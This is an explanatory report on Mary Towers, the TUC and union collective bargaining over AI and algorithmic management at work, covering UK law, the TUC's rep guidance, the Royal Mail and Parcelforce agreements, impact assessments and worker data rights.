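# Mary Towers on collective bargaining and the role of unions in governing AI at work

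## Mary Towers and the case for bargaining over AI at work

Mary Towers is a British employment lawyer who led the work on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Trades Union Congress (TUC) until May 2025. The TUC is the federation of most large British unions. It campaigns and issues guidance, and leaves negotiation with employers to its member unions. Towers argues that workers should help decide how their employers buy, design and use AI, and that collective bargaining is the best way to give them that say. Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer, or a group of employers, and a union acting for a group of workers. The written outcome is called a collective agreement.

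Towers began her career at a London law firm, according to the OECD's speaker biography, *Mary Towers*. She then worked as an in-house lawyer for an education union and as a writer on employment law before joining the TUC as an employment rights policy officer. There she ran a project on algorithmic management systems, supported by a working group of unions. These systems are software that does part or all of a manager's job, such as hiring, allocating tasks, monitoring or rating workers. The project's output included research on workers' experience, a legal report, a manifesto and guidance for union reps, the workers who represent fellow members at their workplace. She left the TUC in May 2025, according to its staff page.

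Towers's interviews closely follow the TUC's 2021 manifesto, *Dignity at work and the AI revolution*. In it the TUC calls collective agreements on technology and data "the most effective way to ensure worker interests are respected". It also asks for laws requiring employers to consult unions about "high-risk" AI, keep a register of such systems and offer human review of their decisions. The burden of proof in discrimination claims over these systems would shift to the employer. Workers would gain a right to "data reciprocity", which would let them collect and combine workplace data as their employers do. The TUC wanted "high-risk" defined as broadly as possible without inhibiting harmless uses, and left the details to guidance for each sector.

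### What British law gives a union

An employer recognises a union when it accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union may bargain for a defined group of workers. The employer must then, by law, disclose information the union needs for bargaining, consult it before large-scale redundancies and give its reps paid time off for their duties. Where recognition is voluntary, the two sides choose what to negotiate about.

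If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition where enough workers support it. Parliament created this route in the Employment Relations Act 1999 and limited compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. The employer must meet the union and discuss those terms but need not concede anything. A union could raise a scheduling algorithm under "hours" or a pay algorithm under "pay", but the decision to buy a monitoring system falls outside the list.

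Caroline Lloyd, a professor at Cardiff University, makes the same point in ITPro's *With AI on the rise, is it time to join a union?*, for which Towers also gave an interview. Lloyd says that even a recognised union has no right to consultation or negotiation over new technology. This slightly overstates the case. Employers must consult union safety reps about the health and safety consequences of new technology, and some must consult on major changes to work organisation if their employees have set up a formal arrangement for it, though neither duty amounts to bargaining. Lloyd contrasts Britain with Germany and Norway, where the law limits the surveillance of individual workers, and unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent staff) help to enforce the limits.

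A British collective agreement is also hard to enforce in court. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, courts presume that the parties did not intend a binding contract unless the agreement is in writing and states that they did. Few agreements state this, because unions and employers have traditionally preferred to keep judges out of their dealings. A worker may still be able to sue over a term that has become part of their employment contract. A pay rate becomes part of the contract much more readily than a promise to consult a committee before buying software, and most of what Towers would put into an agreement is of the second kind. If the employer breaks such a promise, the union has to rely on the disputes procedure, publicity or industrial action.

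Employers can withdraw from voluntary arrangements too. *Motions passed at General meetings 2026* (2026), from the Open University branch of the University and College Union (UCU), records that the University of Brighton gave notice in September 2026 to end its recognition agreement and 28 collective agreements from June 2027.

Collective agreements covered roughly a quarter of British employees in the early 2020s, according to the government's Labour Force Survey, and a much smaller share in the private sector. The Employment Rights Act 2025 should make union recognition easier to win. It lets a simple majority of votes decide a recognition ballot, dropping the rule that supporters must also make up at least 40 per cent of the whole bargaining unit, and it gives unions a route to workplace access. Unions still object to the list of topics employers must bargain over. In its July 2026 submission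 to a parliamentary committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the TUC welcomed the Act and asked the government to extend statutory bargaining to new technologies and AI.

### Her argument

Towers set out her position most fully in an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Her starting point was that workers are "the true experts on their roles and their relations in the workplace", so anyone who decides on an AI system without them lacks information that only they have.

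Garfield Hylton, an Amazon warehouse worker from Coventry and a member of the GMB union, gave an example at a House of Commons event in June 2023, which Towers chaired jointly with Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data. He described discipline that depended on opaque and shifting performance targets. The system made no meaningful adjustment for faults in the warehouse's own processes, or for a worker's injury or illness. A manager who sees only the numbers may miss process faults that people on the warehouse floor notice at once.

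Hylton's case also bears on the problem of secrecy. Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that work intensification, damage to health, unfairness and discrimination persist partly because people lack information about the technology and do not understand how employers use it. A worker with a poor rating cannot tell whether colleagues were treated the same way, while a union can collect cases and look for a pattern. But Towers said that these harms are hard for "workers and trade unions" to challenge, and a union without access to the system has much the same problem as its members. She therefore wants agreements that set up an algorithm or data committee and require the employer to hire an expert to assist the committee.

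In the ITPro interview, she warned that employers might introduce AI tools in ways that benefit only themselves and technology companies, and described the TUC as "very pro-innovation but very anti-unfairness". Evidence the TUC collected in 2026 gives her warning some support. Oxford University researchers found that after Uber introduced algorithmic pricing in 2023, passengers paid more per trip while drivers' hourly income, before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19.

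A King's College London study in the same submission is harder to reconcile with the case for bargaining. Firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average, and junior posts by 5.8 per cent, while average pay in those firms rose by more than £1,300. Some of that rise may only reflect fewer junior salaries in the average. Still, the clearest losers were people the firms did not hire. They belong to no bargaining unit, so a union could negotiate well for existing staff without making them any better off.

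Towers proposes an agreement that gives workers a say in AI systems from development and purchase through to daily use. It could include a right to trial a system, a right to reject certain applications and a role in algorithmic impact assessments. These are structured studies of how a system may affect people, carried out before its introduction and repeated during use. She calls the result co-governance, meaning that workers and the employer jointly decide on and oversee a technology, and in 2023 she cited the Writers Guild of America's new agreement as an example. However, most employers buy their systems, and a union has no bargaining relationship with the company that built them. In practice, the union can influence design only through the employer's purchasing decisions, so workers who get a say only after the purchase contract is signed are too late to secure much of what she wants.

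Towers has never presented bargaining as sufficient. She told ITPro that regulation must draw some "absolute red lines" by banning certain uses of technology outright, and gave discriminatory data processing as an example. She added that workers should always know when and how AI is making decisions about them. A legal minimum protects people who have no union and stops weak unions from trading away basic protections. When ITPro asked which single government policy she would change, she chose stronger support for unions, collective bargaining and consultation. She therefore wants the law both to set minimum protections and to help unions negotiate for more. By late 2023 the TUC was drafting a model AI and employment bill along these lines.

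At the Commons event Hylton argued more bluntly for legislation, saying that Amazon and similar firms had no incentive to change while the government's AI principles were not legally binding. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, doubted how much new law was necessary but agreed that technology companies do not do what legislators want unless the law requires it. Connected by Data reports that Towers closed the meeting by describing unions as "a vital collective counterbalance to purely corporate interests".

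### Present harms and advanced AI

The 2023 summit concentrated on "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that for the TUC the definition of frontier AI was "quite a distant and technical question". She accepted that the risks of artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across most kinds of work, were "worthy of consideration and attention", but insisted that governments must not overlook immediate risks while considering future ones. She thought generative AI had worsened existing problems of privacy and inequality, and worried that employers might use it to break jobs into small tasks and give them to different people on insecure terms.

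The summit had good reason to focus on the risks of advanced AI. A firm can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, but there may be no chance to correct the mistake if developers lose control of a very capable system or someone uses one to help make a weapon. Governments would have to prepare before the capability arrives. A workplace agreement does not address these risks, because it binds the employer who uses a model and not the laboratory that trains it. Towers's position is compatible with all of this. She objected to how attention was divided, but offered no evidence that work on advanced AI takes effort away from addressing present harms. Her other complaint, that politicians and technology executives should not settle such questions by themselves, applies to both kinds of risk.

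Advanced AI also matters more to Towers's argument than the interview suggests. Unions can bargain because employers need labour. *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025), the TUC's first large policy paper on AI after she left, warned that if machines take over more tasks, workers may become less able to secure a fair share of what they produce. Such automation would also weaken the threat of a strike, and with it the collective bargaining that Towers recommends. The TUC called a rapid collapse in employment unlikely, but it also wrote that today's AI systems are "the least capable they will ever be" and asked for unions to inform research at the government's AI Safety Institute.

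### Workers without a union

Most British workers have no union to bargain for them, as Lloyd pointed out in ITPro, and many unions struggle to win recognition. The TUC itself names low-paid platform work and professional services as sectors that are highly exposed to AI but have very little union presence. At Hylton's workplace in Coventry, GMB had enough members to strike, but it narrowly lost a statutory recognition ballot in July 2024 and so gained no right to bargain with Amazon, even over performance targets.

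*Strike while AI is hot*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, proposes a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult the workforce about it, whether or not a union is present. This duty would reach the workers whom Towers's agreements miss. It also proposes a levy to fund a "portable benefits wallet" that each worker could spend on union membership, legal help or training, and keep when changing jobs. The wallet is less relevant to Towers's purpose, because a training credit helps a worker leave a badly run workplace but gives them no say over the system that made it so.

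The TUC's answer is sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate minimum terms for a whole industry, including firms with no union members. The government has adopted the idea for social care, and the TUC wants a framework for extending it to other sectors, with AI standards among the topics negotiated. This would deal with the objection, but it needs legislation and, in most industries, employers' organisations willing to negotiate.

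The objection limits how widely Towers's view applies, but it doesn't dispute what she thinks a good agreement can achieve where a strong union exists. In most of the private sector, any protection workers have against algorithmic management in the next few years will have to come from legislation, so her proposals for new laws matter more there than her better-known work on collective bargaining.

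### Does consultation slow useful adoption?

Rights to trial and reject a system, and an impact assessment before its introduction, all take time, and the delay can harm workers as well as employers. In Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by the TUC, social workers widely report that AI transcription tools cut their paperwork and let them give more attention to the people they help. A year of negotiation would have postponed that benefit. Software also changes quickly, so a committee that must approve each update could fall permanently behind. But social workers remain legally accountable for errors in the tools' notes, a problem that early consultation might have settled.

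The TUC argued the opposite in July 2026. It described British AI adoption as "broad but shallow" and said the promised productivity gains have not arrived largely because employers routinely exclude workers from decisions about the technology. Workers can tell where a tool will help, notice its errors and identify the training that people need. On the TUC's account, employers who leave them out get high usage figures but little other benefit.

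The mechanism is plausible and has at least one good example. In 2016 the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for publicly funded cases, introduced a system that automated the assessment of barristers' claims. It did not consult its case workers. The TUC reports that the system got 19 per cent of claims wrong, against 3 per cent for the case workers, and that a union rep was central to identifying the fault. However, the example comes from campaigners who were looking for such failures, and the system dates from well before the present generation of AI.

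The evidence for the general claim is thin. The TUC supports its statement that exclusion is a key barrier to adoption with a set of company case studies from the Institute for the Future of Work, a Microsoft research report and a Stanford University piece on what workers want from AI. Case studies can show how exclusion causes trouble, but not how much of a national productivity shortfall it explains. The Stanford piece covers what workers want, which may not be what raises output. Microsoft did report that centring worker voice in AI design boosts productivity, but involving staff in design is much looser than negotiating with a union. None of these sources compares similar firms with and without bargaining over AI. Social Europe's *Introducing AI at work* summarises an OECD finding that AI tends to work out better where employers consult workers. That finding comes from surveys, which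 leave open whether consultation improves results or well-run firms simply consult more.

Some of the TUC's other evidence counts against its explanation that leaving workers out holds productivity back. It cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI than without. That trial used tools from early 2025, which later models have far surpassed, and the developers were free to decide how to use them, so exclusion cannot explain the result. In a University of California study of an American technology company, employees took up AI voluntarily and ended up working faster, on more tasks and for more hours of the day. This is an argument for limits that a workforce sets collectively, since no individual wants to be the slow one, but it does not support the TUC's explanation.

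So the TUC has a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that consultation necessarily slows AI adoption, but it has not established that excluding workers is the main cause of disappointing returns. No one in this debate has measured the losses from delay either, and these will vary a great deal between a transcription tool that staff want and a monitoring system that they do not.

### TUC policy since May 2025

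After Towers left, the TUC turned her preference for bargaining into a specific legal demand. In the August 2025 strategy, it asked the government to reform statutory recognition so that the compulsory bargaining topics include training, work organisation and the introduction of new technologies. It tied this to a "digital dividend", the share of productivity gains that workers might take as higher wages, shorter hours or better conditions. It also proposed that elected worker directors fill a third of board seats at companies with more than 250 staff, so that workers would help decide technology strategy well before a system is introduced.

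The TUC has had more success with training than with legislation. According to its *General Council Report 2026* (2026), it worked with hundreds of reps, officers and senior leaders on AI over the year and held a forum to speed up negotiations. Labour's manifesto promise of an AI bill had "not materialised".

At its annual Congress in 2026, the TUC passed composite 13, a motion on AI at work. The vote was unanimous, according to a notice from the Communication Workers Union's Eastern No5 Branch, *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). A composite merges motions from different unions, and this one's title combines the titles of two motions in the TUC's *Congress 2026 Provisional Agenda* (2026). In one, the Communication Workers Union called for a national AI plan that gives workers' rights and public safety as much weight as economic growth. In the other, Aegis, a union with members in financial services,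 asked the TUC to campaign for a law that would make employers "engage, consult and negotiate" with recognised unions before introducing AI that affects jobs, terms or ways of working.

The duty in the Aegis text goes further than the TUC's 2021 manifesto, which sought a duty to consult, and only about high-risk systems. The Aegis duty would still apply only where an employer already recognises a union. Aegis also asked the TUC to develop model collective agreements on AI for negotiators to use.

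## How the TUC guidance prepares a union rep to negotiate

The TUC published two guides for union reps while Towers led its AI project. *When AI Is the Boss* (2021) introduces reps to how AI systems manage people, the problems this causes for workers and what unions can do about them. *People-Powered Technology* (2022) is for reps who have read the first guide and want to negotiate an agreement on algorithmic management. The TUC still includes both in its *AI guides for union officers and reps*.

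### Preparing for talks

A rep starts by learning how an algorithmic management system works. In the TUC's breakdown, software collects data about a worker, such as a driver's location and hours, analyses it and produces a result. The result may be a rating for a manager to consider, a nudge such as a higher rate for driving in a particular area, or a decision with no human involvement, such as cutting off a driver's access to a platform. The difference matters in negotiations because a rep can ask a manager to reconsider a rating but may have nobody to ask about an automatic cut-off.

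The rep then works out how the system affects members. In one of the TUC's examples, an algorithm shows advertisements for a nursery assistant only to women because data shows that women do more childcare than men. A man who never sees the advertisement doesn't know he has anything to complain about, so reps have to look for this kind of harm. The TUC also wants them to ask whose interests the system serves, since an employer may cut costs without passing any of the benefit to staff.

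The rep prepares mostly by investigating. The rep finds out which manager is responsible for the system and lists the objections the employer is likely to raise: that another company owns the technology, that a commercial contract prevents disclosure, or that the organisation cannot operate without the system. The rep also checks whether the employer recognises the union and whether older agreements, for example on CCTV, already cover some of the issues. If the employer does not recognise the union, the TUC advises reps to rely on other legal safeguards for the time being and to use workers' concerns about technology to recruit members.

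Next, the rep lists the employer's existing duties on health and safety, equality, data protection and consultation, and asks how the employer has documented its compliance. The union then doesn't have to bargain for what the law already provides, and can make sure the agreement doesn't fall below the legal minimum. The rep also checks the purchase contract, because an employer may be unable to deliver a change the union has won if only the supplier can alter the software.

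Finally, the rep maps the systems already in use, including any functions the employer has not switched on. A tracker bought for planning routes might also be able to score a driver's braking, and the employer could start using that function without buying anything new.

### What to put in the agreement

Many unions already have "new technology" agreements, but these may not cover systems that were in place before the talks. The TUC therefore recommends defining the technology covered broadly, to include existing systems and anything that uses workers' data, monitors them or affects their terms. It also recommends that the union's rights apply again when a system changes fundamentally or the employer puts it to a new use. Otherwise, a union could approve a harmless tool and have no say over later changes to the tool or its use.

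The TUC recommends red lines for some uses of AI, including fully automated dismissal, emotion analysis and software that predicts which workers will exercise a legal right such as joining a union. It quotes a clause from the union Community that rules out fully automated decisions wherever they may significantly affect access to work, terms or job quality. But the same clause lets either side ask a joint technology forum to review the ban.

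A joint committee is meant to offset the employer's advantage in time and expertise. Unite's model new technology agreement provides for a negotiating committee that can call on experts, a sub-committee of shop stewards and specialist reps with paid time for the work. It also requires the employer to set up a fund to support them. The TUC also points to Germany, where employers must pay for an expert when a works council assesses AI. At BT, members of the union Prospect set up a data rights sub-committee and obtained assurances about monitoring data and the use of machine learning to redesign work.

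When the TUC wrote the guide, data protection law gave workers a right to human review only of fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This did not help a worker whose manager had genuinely weighed the software's rating before deciding. The TUC wants agreements to create a universal right to human review. It also worries that managers who stop making decisions about people will lose the judgement to make them well. The guidance doesn't settle how much power the reviewer should have, but a review is of little use if the reviewer cannot see the data or overturn the result.

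Unite's model commits the employer to reinvest savings from new technology in "more and better jobs" and, where relevant, to use the technology to cut working time without cutting pay. The quoted wording includes no method for calculating the savings. A union would do well to agree on one before the system arrives, while there is still a record of costs and staffing to compare with.

When an employer proposes a system, the TUC wants the committee to act as a gatekeeper, with a range of possible responses:

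- accept the system as presented
- ask for more information
- require continuing monitoring and scrutiny
- hold a trial for a set period and negotiate again afterwards, with a fresh trial if the system changes or its purpose widens
- postpone adoption until an algorithmic impact assessment is complete
- require adjustments, including to the variables the system uses and the weight it gives them
- reject the system outright.

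British law gives a union no general right to insist on any of these, so the union has to win them in negotiation. Employers will probably concede information and trials much more readily than a right of rejection.

### The Royal Mail agreement: a trial without a veto

The TUC illustrates the right to a trial with an agreement between Royal Mail and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), the *RMG & CWU Key Principles Framework Agreement (The Pathway to Change)* (2020). Negotiators reached it on 18 December 2020, and the union told its branches that the agreement had ended a two-year dispute (CWU, 2020).

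Suppose Royal Mail wants software to plan delivery rounds. It must consult the CWU fully at the concept stage, and early enough for the union to help shape the trial. Terms of reference then set out what the trial will involve, where it will happen and what counts as success. The trial can last up to 90 days. Meeting the success criteria "will trigger deployment, subject to business case approval".

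Under this clause, the CWU cannot veto the software after a successful trial, and all that remains is a judgement about the business case. The union therefore has the most influence while the two sides are discussing the criteria. If the only test is whether rounds get shorter, software that shortens them by exhausting people will pass. The same software might fail if the criteria also limited overtime or injuries. Even good criteria can miss problems that take more than 90 days to appear, and a spring trial cannot show how the software handles the Christmas workload.

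The clause also falls short of the TUC's description of a trial, which includes another round of negotiation after the results. The CWU could still raise a dispute, and it is better placed to do so than most British unions because its dispute procedure with Royal Mail is legally binding. The agreement sets a one-month limit for trying to resolve a national dispute. But the procedure obliges the company only to go through the stages of a dispute, not to give way.

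Two systems in the agreement show how much momentum a rollout can have. Royal Mail was to introduce Scan In/Scan Out, which records when staff start and finish work, at all its offices from January 2021. It promised not to use the data for automatic cuts to contractual pay. A three-month trial of Resource Scheduler was to restart in February, and the two sides would agree a rollout plan "in parallel with" their review of the results. Planning the rollout during the review makes it hard to judge the trial with an open mind.

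In its summary of the deal, the CWU nevertheless described the technology terms as "ground-breaking protections" that would keep decisions with the local manager and rep. The trial procedure developed from frameworks in a 2010 agreement, and the CWU's *Pathway to Change* (2021) records that the two sides had used those frameworks extensively for new equipment and working methods across the network. A union with that experience may reasonably prefer a predictable role in every trial to a veto that the employer would never concede.

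Parcelforce, Royal Mail's express parcels business, made a stricter agreement with the CWU in August 2021 for a pilot of Trimble, a system that monitors how drivers handle their vehicles. According to the passages quoted by the TUC, each driver's performance data would remain confidential to that driver. Managers could not display it on notice boards, put it in league tables or use it for individual performance management. Parcelforce also agreed to offer local reps training that would give them the same overview of the system as depot managers.

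The CWU did obtain a veto on one point. Parcelforce could not use any other function of Trimble unless the union expressly agreed at national level. This addresses the dormant functions that the TUC tells reps to look for.

### What happened to the promises

Royal Mail's delivery staff carry handheld devices called Postal Digital Assistants, which record where they go. In 2018 Royal Mail and the CWU agreed that managers would use the data to balance workloads, and in 2020 Royal Mail promised to respect the data principles they had agreed in 2018. In January 2023 its chief executive, Simon Thompson, gave MPs assurances about the devices. Many postal workers disputed what he said, and the MPs recalled him in February after receiving nearly 1,500 messages.

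The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) describes the material committee members put to Thompson. Route maps from one office had yellow dots wherever a worker had stood still, with larger dots for longer stops. Another office had displayed a chart comparing individual workers' stop times on a single day. A whiteboard in a third listed workers and their delivery speeds alongside the words "don't get caught". Thompson accepted that the chart breached both company policy and the agreement with the CWU, and that the whiteboard breached policy.

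Thompson denied that Royal Mail used the data to manage performance. He said he had found only 16 conduct cases that referred to it over three months and 3.6 million delivery rounds. But a conduct case is a serious formal step, and his figure would not include the less formal treatment many workers were complaining about, such as a manager calling them in to explain their speed. One delivery office manager wrote that senior staff asked for the names of slower workers and checked whether anyone had challenged those workers, which would not appear in the figure either.

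The executives also disagreed about what the company had promised. Thompson told the committee that managers could not use the data in any form of performance management. Keith Williams, who chaired the parent company and had been "involved a little bit" in the agreement, remembered a promise that the data would not be the only source of information in disciplinary cases. Ricky McAulay, the operations development director, said that managers could follow up an unusually long stop with a conversation. If executives understood the limits so differently, local managers were unlikely to apply them consistently.

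Post & Parcel's *Royal Mail has systemically failed to deliver against parts of its Universal Service Obligation* reproduces the committee's March 2023 conclusion that Royal Mail had used the data to track workers' speed and manage their performance. It had done so explicitly in disciplinary cases, and informally when local managers used the data to discourage people from stopping on their rounds.

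It is harder to say how common the practice was. The messages came from workers who chose to write during a bitter strike, and McAulay pointed out that the MPs had shown three displays from a network of 1,250 delivery units. But the displays were real, and the messages came from across the country. They show that a national promise to the union did not stop managers in some offices from ranking their staff. The evidence concerned Royal Mail's postal workers, so it doesn't show that Parcelforce broke its own agreement.

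It is also unclear how far the union had tried to enforce the 2018 terms. Ian Lavery, a Labour MP, asked whether the CWU had complained to Royal Mail about the devices, and the executives did not answer.

A new agreement ended the dispute later in 2023. CWU told members in *We Are Still Here* (2023) that it had "secured guarantees" that Royal Mail would use individual data only in a supportive manner, for coaching. The actual terms are looser. Royal Mail Group and CWU agreed that data would help managers understand individual performance, and that investigators could use it in exceptional cases of possible gross misconduct. The company could not track individuals in real time, and the ban on league tables remained. The terms also covered Parcelforce and revised the data provisions of earlier agreements, so they appear to have weakened the flat ban on individual performance management that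 Parcelforce drivers had won in 2021.

CWU members approved the deal with 75.84 per cent of the vote, according to Royal Mail (2023). They were also voting on pay, job security and working hours, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the data terms.

The main lesson for a rep drafting a similar clause is that a ban needs a way to detect breaches. Parcelforce's offer to train reps on the system was a useful start. A union could also ask for a record of each time a manager opens an individual's data, and for a plain statement of what the manager may then say to that person.

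### What an impact assessment adds

The 2022 guide only outlined algorithmic impact assessments, and the TUC hoped to publish more. The fuller version came in June 2024, when *GWAIA* (Gilbert, Thomas and Brewin, 2024) adapted the Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment for union reps. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) originally designed the process to help employers and engineers involve workers (IFOW, *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, 2023).

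The assessment begins before the system is in use, when workers and the employer try to anticipate its risks and opportunities. They then agree how to reduce the risks and make the most of any benefits for workers, and they continue to monitor the system once it is running. An accompanying toolkit from IFOW breaks "good work" into ten dimensions, so the discussion can cover much more than privacy. In its earlier outline, the TUC suggested that an assessment should identify the groups affected, examine effects on equality, safety and job quality, include a technical audit and propose adjustments.

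This makes several of the committee's responses more useful. If a union postpones a system until an assessment is done, it has a defined task to complete, so the employer will find it harder to dismiss the delay as obstruction. The findings can also provide the success criteria for a trial. At Royal Mail, an assessment might have covered in advance which managers would see stop times and what they could do with them. Later monitoring would have given reps a reason to check whether practice in delivery offices matched the assessment.

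However, an assessment does not oblige an employer to act on its findings, and British law did not require these assessments when the TUC wrote the guide. The TUC therefore advises unions to write the process into the collective agreement and to reserve the right to call for a new assessment at any time, particularly where a system learns from data and may change.

### The 2026 forum and generative AI

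In March 2026 the TUC brought together more than 50 reps, union officers, lawyers, academics and campaigners for a Collective Bargaining on AI Forum. The TUC's *Workers and Machines* reports that participants worked on turning the TUC's model AI bill into clauses for collective agreements. The 2022 guide had instead drawn most of its clauses from agreements and union templates. Speakers from the CWU, the probation union Napo and the performers' union Equity described very different problems, and the TUC concluded that each sector needs its own response. The forum also examined American agreements.

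One rep left feeling "much more confident" about advising on AI policies. The TUC promised to continue the work, but Aegis asked for model agreements later in the year, which suggests that negotiators still lacked a finished text to use.

They need one partly because the 2022 guide covers only some of the AI now used at work. The TUC wrote it about systems that manage people, and its glossary explicitly excludes other uses, such as synthetic copies of performers' voices, along with their effects on roles and job quality. Generative AI often does part of the job itself, so a rep may now need to negotiate over how many staff a department keeps, who is responsible for errors in AI-generated drafts, or whether the employer can train a model on its employees' work. The guide's clauses on retraining and sharing savings help with staffing, but it offers little on the other two issues.

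Some of the guidance's methods are also harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. The Parcelforce agreement could limit Trimble to named functions because Trimble was built for a particular job, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of functions. An employer might buy one for writing emails, and a manager could then use it to draft appraisals or compare employees without any new purchase for the committee to examine. The supplier may also update the model during a 90-day trial, so the employer may deploy a slightly different version from the one the union tested. The TUC's advice to reopen talks when a system changes or is put to a new use is still sound, but the agreement would have to define what counts as a change and require the employer to report it.

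Union officers in the creative industries told the Wales TUC that they were working on this kind of bargaining. In the Wales TUC's *AI and collective bargaining*, one officer who had represented call centre staff said that established union principles still applied. For example, unions could use an argument about "reasonable practice" against overbearing surveillance, whatever software was behind it. The Wales TUC agreed that existing methods are still valuable, but found that trade unionists also need to understand AI better and need new tactics for dealing with it.

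## Negotiating over data and algorithms

If a union knows that an employer disciplines workers whose productivity scores fall below a target, it can argue that the target is too high. But unless it knows how the software calculates the score, it can't tell whether a toilet break counts as idle time or whether the score allows for the weight of the boxes a worker handles, so it can't ask the employer to change either. Acas, the public body that promotes good industrial relations, says in its code of practice, *Disclosure of Information to Trade Unions for Collective Bargaining Purposes* (1998), that a lack of information may impede a union if the information would influence what it claims, how it argues or what it agrees to.

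Many unions have had to trust employers to keep their word. For *The Datafied Workplace and Trade Unions in the UK* (2023), Brand, Dencik and Murphy interviewed officials from 15 British union bodies in 2021. Officials from the CWU and the transport union TSSA said employers had broken assurances about vehicle trackers. The TSSA official said agreements "rely on the honesty and integrity of the employers".

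### Following the data

The TUC's 2022 guide gives reps questions for four stages in the life of worker data. The stages come from Christina Colclough, a consultant who advises unions on technology. She also sets them out in Social Europe's *Workers' rights*.

When an employer collects data, a union rep should ask what technology gathers it, from which sources, and what rights workers have over the process. The rep should also ask whether any of it is "special category" data, such as health or union membership, which the law protects more strictly. The purpose of the collection needs to be clear from the start. A Unison official told Brand and colleagues about security cameras that ended up recording when people arrived and how long they took for lunch.

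The analysis stage concerns what the employer infers about people and whether they can correct, challenge or delete those inferences. Colclough sees a gap in the law here. A worker can use a payslip to correct a wrong start date, but no document can disprove a prediction that she has a 70 per cent chance of resigning.

For storage, the rep asks where the data is, who can open it and which country's law applies. At the last stage, which Colclough calls off-boarding, the rep asks whether the employer will sell the data, pass it on, reuse it or delete it. The answer should cover the inferences as well as the raw records, since an employer could delete a year of location data and keep the profile it built from it.

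### Asking how the system works

The TUC suggests that an agreement should entitle the union to information about the system itself:

- who developed it and who is implementing it
- its objectives
- its training data and other data sources
- the variables it uses and the weight or priority of each
- the percentage of false positives and false negatives that the developer expects or has found
- any impact study or independent audit, including the results
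- plans to evaluate and adjust the system if it causes harm.

If the system uses AI, the union should also ask how its developers defined the problem and how they divided the data for training and other purposes.

Error rates can mislead when they are given without the number of workers involved. Suppose software looks for timesheet fraud among 1,000 workers, ten of whom are cheating. It catches all ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest workers, or about 20 people. About two in three of its accusations are therefore false.

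A second invented example shows why the weights matter. A warehouse scores its pickers out of 100, with speed counting for 80 per cent and accuracy for 20 per cent. Anyone who scores below 75 must attend a performance meeting. Amina picks heavy goods slowly and accurately, while Ben picks light goods quickly and makes more mistakes.

| | Speed | Accuracy | Score with speed at 80% | Score with speed at 50% |
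|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 65 | 95 | 71 | 80 |
| Ben | 85 | 60 | 80 | 72.5 |

If the union negotiates the weight given to speed down to 50 per cent, Amina now passes and Ben now fails, although both members work just as they did before.

The union might do better to leave the weights alone and change how the software measures speed. If an allowance for heavy goods raised Amina's speed to 75, she would score 79 under the original weights and Ben would keep his 80. The TUC guide similarly suggests that workers could define a fairer metric themselves and propose it to the employer. To choose between these changes, the union would need anonymised scores for the whole workforce to count how many people each would help or harm.

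### What the law lets a union find out

A recognised union can ask for information under section 181 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. The employer must disclose what it holds if lacking the information would materially impede the union's negotiators and disclosing it would be good industrial relations practice. Acas gives examples of such information that fit algorithmic management quite well, including appraisal systems, productivity data, planned changes in equipment and earnings broken down by sex.

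The duty covers only the matters on which the employer recognises the union, which may be just pay, hours and holidays. Under section 182 of the 1992 Act, the employer can also withhold information that:

- someone gave it in confidence
- relates to a specific individual who has not consented
- would cause the business substantial injury, for reasons other than its effect on bargaining.

The employer does not have to hand over original documents, or to compile information if the work would be out of proportion to the information's value in bargaining.

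If an employer refuses to disclose information, the union can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can specify what the employer should have disclosed and set a deadline. If the employer still refuses, the committee can award better terms and conditions, which become part of workers' contracts. That puts pressure on the employer, but the union may never see the information.

Health and safety law offers another route. The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 require employers to consult safety reps about new technology and to give them the information they need for their role. If a picking target is causing back injuries, a safety rep has good reason to ask how the software sets it, even if the union has no right to bargain over the software.

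Data protection law helps workers whether or not they have a union. Workers can make a subject access request for a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them. An employer planning a high-risk use of data must carry out a data protection impact assessment and, where appropriate, ask workers or their representatives for their views.

The TUC's briefing for MPs, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, cites an Amsterdam appeal court case over "robo-firing" in which drivers successfully relied on their rights over access and automated decisions. But an access request gives a worker only their own data. Colclough suggests that unions coordinate requests across a company, which would let them compare cases, provided employers cooperate. An official from the bakers' union told Brand and colleagues that employers would not hand over CCTV footage even in response to an access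 request.

### Towers's evidence to Parliament

In 2023 the Conservative government proposed to weaken both the right of access and the rules on impact assessments. Towers gave evidence on the plan to a Commons committee on 10 May, alongside Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect. Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) records the session.

Towers told the MPs that the bill would reduce workers' collective rights. She called the duty to consult on impact assessments "an absolutely key tool" for unions. The bill would also have let employers refuse access requests that they considered "vexatious or excessive". Towers thought this gave employers too much discretion, because a worker may have good reason to ask several times, as the first answer may reveal what to ask for next.

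Stephanie Peacock, a Labour MP, asked for specific examples of unions using impact assessments successfully. Towers pointed to Prospect's guidance and training for reps, and added that employers had "a very low level of awareness" of their duty to consult. She did not name a workplace where consultation had changed a system. Her answer shows that unions valued the right to be consulted, but not how much they had gained from it.

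She also told the committee that a pay algorithm might offer drivers different rates for the same work, depending on how long it predicted certain groups would wait before accepting a job. Damian Collins, the Conservative MP who later attended the Commons event with Towers, was more concerned about how much paid work each person received. A union investigating both problems would need records of the jobs an app offered and the payments it made.

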